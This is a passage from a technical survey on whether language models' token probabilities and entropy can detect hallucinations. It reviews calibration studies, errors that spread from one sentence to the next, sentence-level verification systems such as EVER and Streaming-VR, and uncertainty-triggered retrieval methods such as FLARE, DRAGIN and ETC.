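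There may be a larger group of high-certainty errors, on questions the model cannot answer at all. *HACK* calls these "uninformed guesses". Both *HACK* and *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* exclude them to show that lack of knowledge is not the only cause of high-certainty errors.

*HACK* also tested methods that make a model decline to answer when it is uncertain. These worked well on errors in general but much worse on errors the model made with high certainty despite knowing the correct answer. Probes on the model's activations did better, especially after training on extra examples of such errors, but they still missed some.

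### Correct answers with low probability

The opposite failure is a correct answer with a low probability, which causes a false alarm. Some false alarms are unavoidable when a model is calibrated. If a calibrated model gives 100 answers a probability of 0.6 each, about 60 are right. A detector that flags all 100 has a precision of about 40%, and improving the model's calibration would not raise that.

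In both papers, Simhi and colleagues found many correct answers below their certainty thresholds, even though the model had answered the same questions correctly in all six earlier attempts. For these questions, low certainty did not mean that the model lacked the fact. Lowering the threshold would remove some false alarms, but more errors would count as certain and go unflagged.

Several spellings of the same answer can also divide its probability, as with Saint Basil's Cathedral. Grouping answers by meaning solves that problem, but confidence can still be too low. When pretrained models in Nakkiran and colleagues' tests reasoned step by step about school mathematics, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, yet its share was well below 100%. Many attempts went wrong in different ways, so that share understated how reliable the most common answer was.

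### Why a model gives a wrong answer when it has the right one

Two papers from 2026 examine what happens inside the model when it chooses the wrong first token. Both report that the right answer is often partly available, but they give different explanations for why the model doesn't choose it.

Yeom and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin the correct answer. They called a wrong final answer a commitment failure if this total was at least 0.2. In nine post-trained Qwen and Llama models, commitment failures made up 16% to 47% of all errors, and the share rose with model size.

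In about four-fifths of these cases, the model chose a possible first token of the correct answer and went wrong later, as in "Adam Levine" for "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" does not show that the model was about to write "Smith". The other cases, in which the first token itself was wrong, made up only 2.9% to 10.2% of all errors.

Yeom and colleagues attribute the strict cases to the way post-training concentrates probability. In models that are small or have only been pretrained, a wrong token often ranks above the correct answer because the correct answer's probability is split among several spellings. In large chatbots, nearly all of the correct answer's probability is on one spelling, but a wrong token has an even higher probability. The average probability of the wrong token rose from 0.31 in the smallest Qwen chatbot to 0.57 in the one with 72 billion parameters. In pretrained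 models, it stayed near 0.30 at every size.

A paper by Valeria Ruscio and Keiran Thompson (2026) shares its main title, *On the Tip of the Tongue*, with Sok and colleagues' study but takes a different approach. Ruscio and Thompson tested eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions from PopQA. They converted the activations of the middle layers into token scores, as if the network had stopped there. They counted an error as "readable" if the first token of the correct answer scored higher at its best layer than up to eight other answers of the same type, such as other cities for a question about a birthplace.

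This method flagged between 23% and 42% of the errors. The researchers also tried two trained methods, which flagged similar numbers of errors but often on different questions. All three methods agreed on only 10% to 16% of the errors. A control trained on random labels flagged 10% to 15%, so part of the apparent hidden knowledge is probably due to chance.

They then edited the final layer's activations, just before the model computes its logits, and measured how often this made the correct first token the most likely one.

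| Edit | Errors in which the correct first token won |
|---|---|
| Raise support for the correct token to the level typical of right answers | 83–92% |
| Set support for the winning wrong token to the level typical of runners-up in right answers | 2.6–7.6% |
| Random change of the same size as the first edit | 0–0.6% |

On this evidence, the main problem is weak support for the correct answer rather than unusually strong support for a wrong one. The readable errors were no easier to repair than the others. The first edit requires knowing the correct answer, so it can't serve as a correction method. Even after this edit, the full answer was right in only 30% to 38% of cases. The edit was also less effective in five pretrained Qwen3 models, where it put the correct token ahead of the wrong one in 47% to 85% of errors.

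Ruscio and Thompson studied different errors from Yeom and colleagues, so their result does not necessarily contradict Yeom and colleagues' emphasis on alternatives with substantial probability. Yeom and colleagues' strict cases include only errors where the correct answer had a probability of at least 0.2. Ruscio and Thompson included every question on which the correct first token was not ranked first. If that token is ranked tenth, lowering the top token's probability just moves the second-ranked token into first place.

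In Yeom and colleagues' cases, a small change to the rival token might be enough. In their largest Qwen chatbot, the wrong token was on average about 1.65 times as probable as the correct answer, which is a difference of only about 0.5 between the logits (ln 1.65 ≈ 0.5). Neither paper tested this edit on large chatbots, so the disagreement is unresolved for the models where Yeom and colleagues consider strong rivals most important.

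Ruscio and Thompson also have evidence about why rewording a question can change the answer. They found pairs of prompts that asked the same question in different formats, where one prompt led to the right answer and the other to a wrong first token. They then copied activations from the successful prompt into the last quarter of the network's layers during the failing prompt's run. The correct token then ranked first in 56% to 89% of pairs, compared with at most 12% when the activations came from a successful prompt about a different question. The wording of a prompt can therefore determine how much support a known fact receives, which fits the errors that Simhi and colleagues produced by changing the setting.

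A detector can catch some commitment failures. When the first token is wrong and the correct answer has a probability of at least 0.2, the wrong token can have a probability of at most 0.8, so it will often look doubtful. Errors that begin correctly are harder to detect. Entropy at the second token can reveal the error "Adam Levine", but in the largest chatbots this entropy stayed close to zero when the first two tokens matched the correct answer and the error came later, as in "George Washington Carver" for "George Washington".

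### Widely repeated falsehoods

A model can also be confident in a false statement because it learned the falsehood in training. Suppose the composer's birth year appears in ten training documents, and nine of them repeat the same wrong year. The loss is lowest when the model gives that year a probability of 0.9. The model is then well calibrated as a predictor of text but wrong about the composer. The calibration argument applies to facts only to the extent that the training text is correct about them.

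This error differs from those in the Simhi papers, where the model can produce the right answer. Here the model may have no better answer to recover, and rewording the question would not help. Summing the probabilities of different spellings would make the wrong year look more certain, and repeated sampling would mostly return the same mistake. Finding the error requires a source outside the model, and a careless search could return one of the nine documents that contain it.

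Good average calibration can hide errors made with high probability. A model that assigns a probability of 0.99 to each of 1,000 answers and gets ten wrong is perfectly calibrated on them. All ten errors could be popular myths, and no probability threshold would separate them from the 990 correct answers.

### After the model has written out its reasoning

Many chatbots now write a chain of reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning usually determines the answer. If the reasoning ends with "so she must have been born in 1871", the model will give "1871" a very high probability in the answer, whether or not the date is correct.

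The probability of an answer a to a question q is an average over all the reasoning r that the model might write:

P(a | q) = Σᵣ P(r | q) · P(a | q, r)

The token probability at the end of one chain gives only the last factor, P(a | q, r), and leaves out the uncertainty about which reasoning the model generates. Suppose that six chains in ten lead to 1871, three to 1874 and one to 1878, and that each chain ends with a probability of 0.99 for its own year. The overall probability of 1871 is about 0.6, but a detector that uses only the final token's probability gets 0.99 every time.

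In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) measured the probability that Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters gave their final answers. The models reasoned about multiple-choice questions, or about whether a user's request was safe, and then gave a one-token answer. The researchers sampled 64 responses to each question. Depending on the model and dataset, the answer token had a probability above 0.99 in 94.6% to 99.9% of responses, whether it was right or wrong.

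They then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer. The model switched to that answer in 92% to 100% of cases and again gave it a probability close to 1. The final token therefore mostly repeats the reasoning's conclusion, even when the reasoning is for another question.

Further reinforcement learning did not fix the problem. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, it cut the 8-billion-parameter model's error rate from 19.5% to 16.2% and its expected calibration error from 16.8% to 14.8%. Both before and after this training, the calibration error was nearly as large as the error rate, as expected from a model that is almost always close to 100% confident. Models trained to answer immediately had a much lower calibration error, 6.0% for the same size, but this comparison does not separate the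 effect of the training method from the effect of reasoning.

Yaldiz and colleagues also tried a different training rule, which pushed the final token's probability towards an even split among the options when the model's answer was wrong. This lowered the calibration error on CommonsenseQA to 10.6%, but accuracy was about one percentage point lower than after ordinary reinforcement learning. The rule needs a fixed list of options, which a chatbot doesn't have when it writes a name or a date.

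Even when probabilities are poorly calibrated, tiny differences near 1 could still rank the answers correctly. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested this in *The Cost of Reasoning* with open models that answer questions about images. Without reasoning, the probability and entropy of the answer tokens were often the best signals of error. Reasoning usually improved accuracy but made these signals worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The effect was stronger in a version of Qwen3-VL trained to reason than in an ordinary version told to reason.

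In one example, a model had to read a length from an image. The right answer was 2 inches, but the model answered 3 both with and without reasoning. With reasoning, its probability for 3 rose sharply as the reasoning converged on that number, and ended higher than without it.

Agreement among ten sampled answers remained reliable in Welch and colleagues' tests and often improved with reasoning. Each sample contains a new chain of reasoning, so agreement can reveal uncertainty about which chain to follow. A score that averaged the ten samples' answer probabilities got worse, because each chain can give high probability to a different answer. Agreement still misses errors that recur across samples. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematics question on which a small model's samples agreed on a wrong result.

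The problem extends to text-only models and other detectors. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) found that step-by-step prompts made hallucinations less frequent but also made various detection methods less effective. They tested both ordinary chatbots and reasoning models.

Other results suggest that the answer's probability keeps some value if the software reads it differently:

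- *PiCSAR* (2025) follows the probability of the final answer sentence by sentence through the reasoning. Chains in which more of the sentences gave that answer a high probability tended to be more accurate.
- *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) cuts off the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Flash after 90% of its length and asks for an answer at that point. Accuracy was not significantly different from accuracy after the full reasoning, and the answer's logits still showed degrees of confidence.

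A developer could also average the token probabilities over the whole reasoning chain, where more of the uncertainty should appear. But according to *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026), this score can partly measure the chain's length. Shorter chains are more often correct, so the score may seem to detect errors when it is only detecting long chains.

Asking a model how confident it is may work better after it has reasoned than before. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models. The reasoning models' stated confidence was better calibrated in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset, and it became more accurate as the reasoning went on. Reasoning can therefore make a model's stated confidence better calibrated while making the probability of its final token less informative.

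The most detailed of these measurements come from multiple-choice questions and questions about images, so they don't show how often a reasoning model assigns a high probability to a wrong name or date in a long factual answer. The same mechanism should apply wherever the reasoning has already stated the fact. A detector would then have to check for low confidence where the name or date first appears in the reasoning.

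## Checking and repairing each sentence before writing the next

If a chatbot corrects a wrong birth year only after finishing its answer, the ages and dates in later sentences may still match the wrong year. Repairing each sentence before the model writes the next could prevent those later errors, if the first error causes them.

### Does one error cause the next?

Varshney and colleagues looked for this pattern in the text-davinci-003 articles whose first five sentences they had checked by hand. A sentence was wrong more often than not if any earlier sentence in the article was wrong, and right more often than not if all the earlier ones were right.

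This correlation doesn't prove that one error causes the next, because differences in topic difficulty could also produce it. For example, half the topics might be easy, with 10% of sentences wrong, and half hard, with 80% wrong. Even if errors within each topic were independent, the second sentence would be wrong 72% of the time after a wrong first sentence and 23% of the time after a right one. Varshney and colleagues did not adjust for topic difficulty.

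Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) provide stronger evidence of causation in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes/no questions, such as whether a number is prime or whether a list of flights connects two cities. Both models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" and then justified that answer. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 is not prime and gave 13 × 745 as a factorization, although that product is 9685. When asked in a separate conversation, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false justifications when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

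Lack of knowledge can't easily explain those errors. But Zhang and colleagues chose questions that the models could not solve in one step, and for which a wrong answer would need a false justification. The effect could be weaker in a biography, where a model can give a wrong birthplace without justifying it.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, changed facts in the first sentence of GPT-4o's biographies, such as Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had the model continue from both the original and the altered version. The table gives the share of facts that an automatic fact-checker found to be supported.

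| First sentence | In the first sentence | In the second sentence | In all later sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| Altered | 83.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% |

The false facts had almost no effect on the rest of the biography. Longer biographies did contain a larger share of errors, but Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model running out of well-learned facts. The test was mild, however, because most facts in the altered sentences were still correct. Little in a biography depends on the exact date of birth, and a wrong profession might have a larger effect.

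Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found a larger effect in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. A claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one, and the ratio rose with model size. In the largest model, the risk was about 50% after a false claim and 29% after a true one. The effect remained when Chakrabarti counted only responses containing both true and false claims. This makes topic difficulty a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, since these responses can contain one error or twenty.

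Chakrabarti also tried to stop one false claim from leading to others. While the model wrote, a stronger model scored the same candidate tokens, and the software lowered the probability of tokens on which the two models disagreed unusually strongly. False claims in the rest of the response fell by 35% to 74%, depending on the model. Some of that improvement may come from the stronger model's knowledge.

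For a system that relies on low confidence, the first error is the best one to catch, because the errors that follow may look less suspicious. In Chakrabarti's data, entropy rose at the first false claim, then lost half of that rise within one token. Semantic entropy was also about 30% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in a series.

Earlier errors also matter in tasks made up of many simple steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models did better when the software removed older turns, including many of the models' own mistakes, from their input. Asking the models to check themselves did not fully solve the problem. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect occurs in such tasks regardless of model size but disappears when the model reasons before answering. Nobody has shown the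 same for long factual answers, where the evidence supports some spread of errors but the extent is still uncertain.

### The Rick Mahler example

Varshney and colleagues built a system that checks and repairs one sentence at a time. They illustrate it with an article about Rick Mahler, an American baseball player:

1. The model writes a sentence saying that Mahler was a Major League Baseball pitcher born in 1953 in Jupiter, Florida.
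2. The model lists the key concepts in its sentence: "Major League Baseball", "pitcher", "1953" and "Jupiter, Florida".
3. The software gives each concept the lowest probability among its tokens and selects the concepts with low scores.
4. Starting with the least certain concept, the model writes a yes/no question to test it, such as "Was Rick Mahler born in Jupiter, Florida?"
5. The software searches the web for the question, and the model answers it using the search results. In this example, the answer is "yes" for 1953 and "no" for Jupiter.
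6. After a "no", the model rewrites the sentence using the search results. Mahler's birthplace becomes Austin, Texas.
7. The software adds the repaired sentence to the article, and the model continues from there.

The same model writes the sentence, lists its key concepts, writes and answers the questions, and makes the repair, using a different prompt for each task. Sentences had about three key concepts on average, so checking all of them takes three searches and six extra calls to the model, three to write the questions and three to answer them. The software can save some of this work by starting the repair after the first "no", but any remaining concepts then go into the repair unchecked.

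Many failed repairs corrected only part of a sentence. In an article on the racer Freddie Frith, the model wrote that he was born in London in 1929 and began his career in 1951. The repair correctly changed his birthplace to Grimsby and his birth year to 1909, but it said his career began in 1935. He won a race that year, but his career had begun in 1930.

A repair can also produce a true sentence about the wrong person. In one case, the model had written that a Harry S. Kennedy was the 35th US president, and the repair changed the name to John F. Kennedy. The new sentence was correct but was no longer about the article's subject.

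### Results with text-davinci-003 and Vicuna

The results are now mainly of historical interest, because both models are several generations old.

| Test | Model alone | With checks and repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sentences in text-davinci-003 articles | 47.5% | 14.5% |
| Wrong sentences in Vicuna 13B articles (ten topics) | 56% | 18% |
| Wrong answers to 50 multi-hop questions | 54% | 26% |

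In a separate test, the repair step fixed 57.6% of the wrong sentences that the web check had flagged. It made 3.06% of the correct sentences flagged by mistake wrong. False alarms therefore added time but rarely introduced errors.

When the software checked every concept, it flagged 86% of the wrong sentences. Repairing 57.6% of those would remove about half of all the errors and lower the error rate from 47.5% to about 25%, counting the few errors that repairs introduce. The measured rate was 14.5%, and the difference of about 10 percentage points is a rough estimate of how much it helped to repair each sentence before writing the next.

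Preventing later errors could explain the difference. But the system can also give the model its search results when it writes the next sentence, which would help even if errors never spread. Varshney and colleagues did not run the same checks on finished articles, so they did not directly measure the benefit of early correction.

The multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts, came from HotpotQA. GPT-3.5 answered them one step at a time, and the system checked each step. With the system, GPT-3.5 got 13 of the 50 questions wrong, compared with 27 on its own and 19 when given the results of an ordinary web search for the question. The six-question gain over ordinary search is weak evidence for checking each step as it is written, because the difference could be due to chance and the system also made more specific searches.

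### What the token probabilities contributed

The system's best detection figure, a recall of 88% for wrong concepts, came from a test in which the software checked every concept by web search, regardless of token probabilities. Precision was 58%, so about four in ten flagged concepts were correct. The published figures imply that about a third of all the concepts were wrong, so the web check was much better than flagging at random. But it also flagged nearly a third of the correct concepts.

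The search results were essential. When the model answered the same questions from memory, recall fell to 46% and precision to 48%.

Checking only low-probability concepts can't achieve higher recall than running the same check on every concept, because it misses any errors in the concepts it skips. It could reduce the number of searches, and perhaps the number of false alarms. Varshney and colleagues measured how recall changed with the probability threshold, but they did not compare low-probability concepts with a random selection of the same size. They describe the probabilities as an optional additional signal.

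Another of their tests did not use the probabilities. They collected 50 questions that contained false assumptions and that GPT-3.5 had answered wrongly, such as why golf balls are bigger than basketballs. GPT-3.5 answered 24% of them correctly when given ordinary search results, and 76% when the system first used search results to correct the question.

To measure how much the probabilities help, a researcher could run three versions of the system on the same topics, with the same model, search engine and repair prompt. One version would check the half of the concepts with the lowest probabilities, another would check a random half, and the third would check all of them.

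Five sentences contained about 16 concepts on average, of which about five would be wrong. A random half of the concepts would include two or three of the wrong ones, so the half with the lowest probabilities would have to include more for the signal to be useful. If checking only that half left no more errors in the finished article than checking every concept, the signal would halve the number of searches needed.

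Nobody seems to have published this test for token probabilities in a sentence-by-sentence system. The closest comparison uses *SimulRAG* (Xu, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2025), a system for scientific questions. It generates several answers, splits them into claims and checks some of them against a scientific simulator, such as a climate model. Xu and colleagues compared ways of choosing which claims to check, keeping the number of checks equal. The table gives F1 scores for GPT-4o on climate questions.

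| How the system chose claims | 15% checked | 25% checked | 45% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.669 | 0.679 | 0.704 |
| By the model's stated confidence | 0.652 | 0.647 | 0.739 |
| By how little support other answers gave | 0.689 | 0.711 | 0.744 |

Checking 25% of the claims, chosen for their poor support, worked better than checking 45% chosen at random, so a good uncertainty signal can avoid many checks. Not every signal helps, since choosing claims by the model's stated confidence worked worse than random choice at the two smaller checking limits. The useful signal here came from comparing several answers, and the corrections were made after the drafts were complete.

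*HALMES* (2026) reports a similar test during generation, using models that describe images. The system adjusts the next-token probabilities when the model's attention patterns (how strongly it draws on different parts of its input) look abnormal, which happens at about 70% of steps. Adjusting a random 70% of steps instead gave hallucination rates 2.3 and 4.5 percentage points higher, on two measures, than adjusting the abnormal steps. This supports targeted intervention, but the system again does not use token probability to decide when to intervene.

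Selective checking may also avoid introducing some errors. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) tested it on mathematics problems, using a trained score to decide when a model's answer needed another check. Selective checking kept most of the corrections gained by checking every answer, with fewer calls to the model. On one dataset, it also avoided the errors introduced when checking every answer turned some right answers into wrong ones. But allowing the model a longer first attempt could still be a better use of the same computation.

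*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, recommends comparing methods at equal computation or waiting time, since a method that can return to an error has more chances to fix it than one that writes in a single pass. The fall from 47.5% to 14.5% is not an equal comparison in this sense, because one model wrote each sentence once and the other could also search and rewrite.

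### EVER checks every concept

Later sentence-by-sentence systems mostly stopped using token probabilities to decide what to check. *EVER* (Kang, Ni and Yao, 2023) kept the main steps of Varshney and colleagues' system but checked all the key concepts in each sentence, in parallel to limit the added delay.

EVER labels each concept as true, false or lacking enough information. If a concept is false, the model corrects it using the evidence. If there isn't enough information, the model rewrites the whole sentence. EVER then checks the new version. In long answers, it marks a sentence "not sure" if it still can't verify it.

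Kang, Ni and Yao examined 300 of the cases labeled as lacking enough information. In 65%, the evidence did not mention the relevant fact, and in another 15%, a reader would have had to infer it. A further 9% were matters of opinion, and 11% had the wrong label. This label therefore often means that the search found no answer, and the statement may still be true.

They tested EVER on biographies. The table gives the percentage of facts that FActScore, the automatic fact-checker, found to be supported.

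| Method | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 36.8 | 71.8 |
| EVER without search | 46.7 | 75.2 |
| RRAR, which searches and corrects after the biography is finished | 37.8 | 74.3 |
| EVER with search during the checks | 76.9 | 94.5 |
| Documents supplied before writing, with no checks | 79.4 | 92.7 |
| EVER with documents before writing and during the checks | 86.4 | 95.8 |

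Access to documents accounts for most of the improvement. Llama 2 did better when it was given documents at the start than when it wrote without them and searched during the checks. When the models already had documents, checking each sentence added 7 percentage points for Llama 2 and 3 for GPT-3.5. These percentages do not measure how much information each biography contained, and a system can raise them by removing doubtful details.

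Early correction may not explain all of EVER's large lead over RRAR, because the two systems also find and revise errors differently. Without search, EVER's lead over late correction was much smaller. With a 65-billion-parameter Llama model, EVER scored 72.9, while CoVe, which has the model question its own finished draft, scored 71.4. The CoVe score came from another paper, so the 1.5-point difference is weak evidence about the effect of timing.

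The checks were also slow. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the three versions of EVER averaged 115 to 196 seconds per biography, compared with 211 seconds for RRAR.

### Streaming verification

*Efficient Real-time Refinement of Language Model Text Generation* (Ko, Baek and Hwang, 2025) introduces Streaming-VR, which replaces EVER's chain of questions with a separate verifier, a Mistral 7B model trained to judge whether the newest sentence is true. If the verifier rejects a sentence, a stronger model rewrites it. Streaming-VR checks every sentence, regardless of the generating model's confidence.

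Streaming-VR's verifier was trained on sentences from reference answers, some of which GPT-4o had paraphrased and others into which it had inserted errors. The table compares Streaming-VR with a version that rewrites the whole answer if any sentence is wrong. The scores measure factual accuracy on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several possible answers. GPT-4o did the rewriting, and the models had no retrieved documents.

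| Model that wrote the answer | No correction | Whole answer rewritten | Sentences rewritten separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 20.7 | 29.6 | 29.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7 | 29.4 | 29.4 |
| GPT-4o | 34.8 | 29.6 | 29.4 |

Rewriting helped the two small models but made GPT-4o's answers worse. Ko and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o overcorrected answers that were already good. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote, checked and rewrote its own answers, its score fell slightly, from 23.7 to 23.3. Rewriting seems to help only when the rewriting model is stronger than the one that wrote the answer.

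The experiment could not test whether early correction improves accuracy, so the equal scores are not evidence that it doesn't. Ko and colleagues split finished answers into sentences and checked them in order. The original model had therefore written the later sentences before any repair. A proper test would let the model continue from the corrected text, as Varshney and colleagues' system does.

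Streaming-VR rewrites single sentences instead of the whole answer, which reduced the number of tokens generated for rewriting by 39.8% on ASQA and 31.5% on a second dataset. With Llama 3.1 8B as the rewriting model, correction took an average of 3.07 seconds, compared with 5.98 seconds for the whole answer.

Ko and colleagues also report that in 26.3% of wrong answers on ASQA and 48.9% on the other dataset, the wrong sentences formed an unbroken run. They interpret this as early mistakes causing the later ones. But an answer whose only wrong sentence is the last one also appears to meet their definition, and a difficult topic could again produce long runs of errors.

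*Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) presents a newer method that checks and corrects mathematical claims while a model is reasoning, without running a model for the checks. Each check takes so little computation that there is less reason to use confidence to choose which claims to check. Checking names and dates usually requires a document or another model, so choosing them by confidence could still save considerable time.

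Some systems with other purposes still use confidence as a trigger. The entity probes of Obeso and colleagues can stop an answer while the model is writing it, but they use activations instead of token probabilities and do not repair the sentence. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) describes a system that uses token probabilities to check claims supplied by a user. The system skips the search if the model gives its verdict a high probability and its reasoning stays consistent under challenge, and searches more deeply if both signals are weak.

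## Retrieving documents when the next sentence is uncertain

A low token probability can also prompt a system to look something up before a sentence becomes part of the answer. When a draft sentence contains low-probability tokens, the system doesn't fact-check it. Instead, it fetches documents from a search engine or text collection and gives them to the model, which is called retrieval, and the model writes the sentence again. Ordinary retrieval searches once, with the user's question, before the model writes anything.

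### FLARE

The best-known system of this kind is FLARE, which Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023) presented in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*. It works as follows:

1. The software searches with the user's question, and the model writes its first sentence using the results.
2. For each later sentence, the model first writes a draft without any documents.
3. If every token in the draft has a probability of at least θ, the draft joins the answer unchanged.
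4. Otherwise, the software turns the draft into a search query and puts the documents it finds in front of the question. The model then writes the sentence again.
5. The process repeats with the next sentence. Each new search replaces the earlier documents, so the input doesn't get too long.

For a draft whose tokens have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the rule is

next sentence = the draft, if min(p₁, …, pₙ) ≥ θ

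next sentence = a new sentence written from retrieved documents, otherwise

With θ = 0 the software never searches after the first sentence, and with θ = 1 it searches for every sentence. Jiang and colleagues used 0.8 on three of their four tasks and 0.4 on the fourth.

A threshold of 0.8 is strict when a single token can trigger retrieval. If 5% of the tokens in correct sentences fall below it for harmless reasons, a correct 20-token sentence has only a 36% chance of passing. False alarms matter less here than in warnings to users, because the user never sees them, but each one slows generation and may retrieve misleading text.

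The draft is a useful query because it shows what the model is about to write, but it may contain the error. In Jiang and colleagues' example, the model drafts "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania", when he attended the University of Delaware. A search for that sentence could return pages about the wrong university. To avoid this, FLARE can mask the doubtful words by deleting every token with a probability below a second threshold β, or it can have another model write a question that the doubtful phrase would answer, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" The two methods worked about equally well.

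Masking removes only low-confidence tokens. In the earlier example of the composer who studied in Prague, it might remove "Vienna" but leave "under the court organist", which could still lead the search to the wrong city.

### What made FLARE work

Jiang and colleagues tested FLARE on text-davinci-003, an older model, so the scores are out of date. The table shows results on 500 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, which require combining facts, such as "Why did the founder of Versus die?" Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer.

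| Method | Exact match |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | 28.2 |
| One search, with the user's question | 39.4 |
| A search for every sentence, with the previous sentence as the query | 39.0 |
| A search for every sentence, with the unmasked draft as the query | 48.8 |
| FLARE, with masking | 51.0 |

FLARE scored 11.6 points higher than a single search. Searching for every sentence, with the unmasked draft as the query, accounted for 9.4 of those points. Most of the gain therefore came from using the next sentence as the query, which doesn't require token probabilities. Masking added the other 2.2 points, or 11 questions.

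The trigger mainly saved searches. When Jiang and colleagues varied θ, the score on 2WikiMultihopQA stopped improving once more than 60% of sentences triggered a search. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions such as "Would a pear sink in water?", the score fell when the share went above 50%. Retrieved documents can lower accuracy on these questions. A single search reduced it from 72.9% to 68.6%, while FLARE raised it to 77.3%. The test had only 229 questions, so FLARE's gain over no retrieval was about ten more correct answers.

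FLARE brought no significant gain on two other datasets. Replies in Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of conversations, average about 20 tokens, which leaves little room for several searches. On ELI5, where questions call for long explanations, neither FLARE nor a single search helped significantly.

### DRAGIN

FLARE's trigger ignores what kind of word is doubtful and whether anything depends on it. Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, proposed a trigger that considers both:

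score(i) = Hᵢ × aᵢ × sᵢ

Hᵢ is the entropy at token i. The second factor, aᵢ, is the highest attention weight that any later token gives to token i. Attention weights set how strongly the network draws on each earlier token. The third factor, sᵢ, is 0 for function words such as "the" and 1 for all other words. The software searches if any token's score exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a chatbot has written "1871" as the composer's birth year, with an entropy of 1.06 (in natural logarithms), and the threshold is 0.6. If a later token, perhaps her age at her first concert, gives the year an attention weight of 0.7, the score is 0.74 and the software searches. It doesn't search if the highest weight from any later token is 0.2, because the score is then only 0.21. The filter prevents false alarms over the choice between "an" and "the", but not between "art" and "painting".

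DRAGIN also uses attention to build the query. It selects the words in the preceding text that received the most attention from the doubtful token and keeps them in their original order. For the birth year, these might be the composer's name and "born". DRAGIN then cuts the answer off at the doubtful token, and the model continues from there with the new documents. Unlike FLARE, it keeps the first part of the sentence.

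The table gives exact match and the average number of searches per question for Llama 2 13B.

| Method | 2WikiMultihopQA | Searches | HotpotQA | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 18.7 | 0 | 22.3 | 0 |
| One search | 24.5 | 1 | 26.3 | 1 |
| A search for every sentence | 27.0 | 3.13 | 26.7 | 4.58 |
| FLARE | 22.4 | 1.59 | 18.0 | 3.38 |
| DRAGIN | 30.4 | 2.63 | 31.4 | 3.51 |

DRAGIN did better than searching for every sentence, with fewer searches. FLARE did surprisingly badly, scoring lower than no retrieval in 9 of 12 cases across three models and four datasets. This may be partly because of how Su and colleagues rebuilt it. FLARE starts every answer with a search, but their version averaged fewer than one search per question in three cases, so they seem to have left out the first search or not counted it. They also used different models from the one Jiang and colleagues designed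 FLARE for.

Su and colleagues also tested the trigger and the query separately. With the same query method for every system, Llama 2 13B scored 18.7 on the reading comprehension dataset IIRC with DRAGIN's trigger, 17.1 with a search for every sentence, and 12.8 with FLARE's trigger. A single search with the user's question gave a higher score, 19.6. On HotpotQA, they kept DRAGIN's trigger and replaced FLARE's query method with DRAGIN's, which raised the score from 26.2 to 31.4. The choice of query therefore mattered at least as much as the timing.

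### Searching when entropy changes suddenly

A trigger that waits for a very uncertain token may act too late. Li, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty Trends for Timely Retrieval in Dynamic RAG*, tried to act earlier by following how entropy changes from token to token. Their method, ETC, leaves out function words and computes the second difference of the entropies:

Δ²Hᵢ = Hᵢ₊₂ − 2Hᵢ₊₁ + Hᵢ

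It then averages the two latest values, giving less weight to the more unusual one, and searches if the magnitude of that average reaches a threshold.

A sudden rise in entropy from 0.2 to 0.3 to 1.2 has a second difference of 0.8, so it can trigger a search. A steady rise from 0.2 to 0.7 to 1.2 has a second difference of 0. A sudden fall from 1.2 to 0.3 to 0.2 also has a second difference of 0.8, although the model is becoming more certain. The formula therefore detects abrupt changes in either direction, which makes it an imperfect measure of growing uncertainty.

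ETC uses DRAGIN's query method, so comparing the two mostly tests the timing of retrieval. Li and colleagues report average scores over four datasets of 0.344 for ETC and 0.307 for DRAGIN with Llama 2 7B, and 0.376 and 0.355 with Vicuna 13B. ETC averaged 1.29 searches per question, compared with 3.31 for DRAGIN and 1.59 for FLARE.

Three experts also examined 100 answers and found that wrong tokens had appeared before the search in 33% of cases with DRAGIN and 22% with ETC. They judged 95% of DRAGIN's searches and 79% of ETC's to be redundant, which Li and colleagues define as searches the model did not need in order to answer correctly. These figures can't fit that definition, because without retrieval their models answered fewer than 20% of this dataset's questions correctly. The experts probably counted every search that failed to improve the answer, including those that left a wrong answer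 wrong. Most searches by both systems still seem to have been no help.

### Comparison with always searching once

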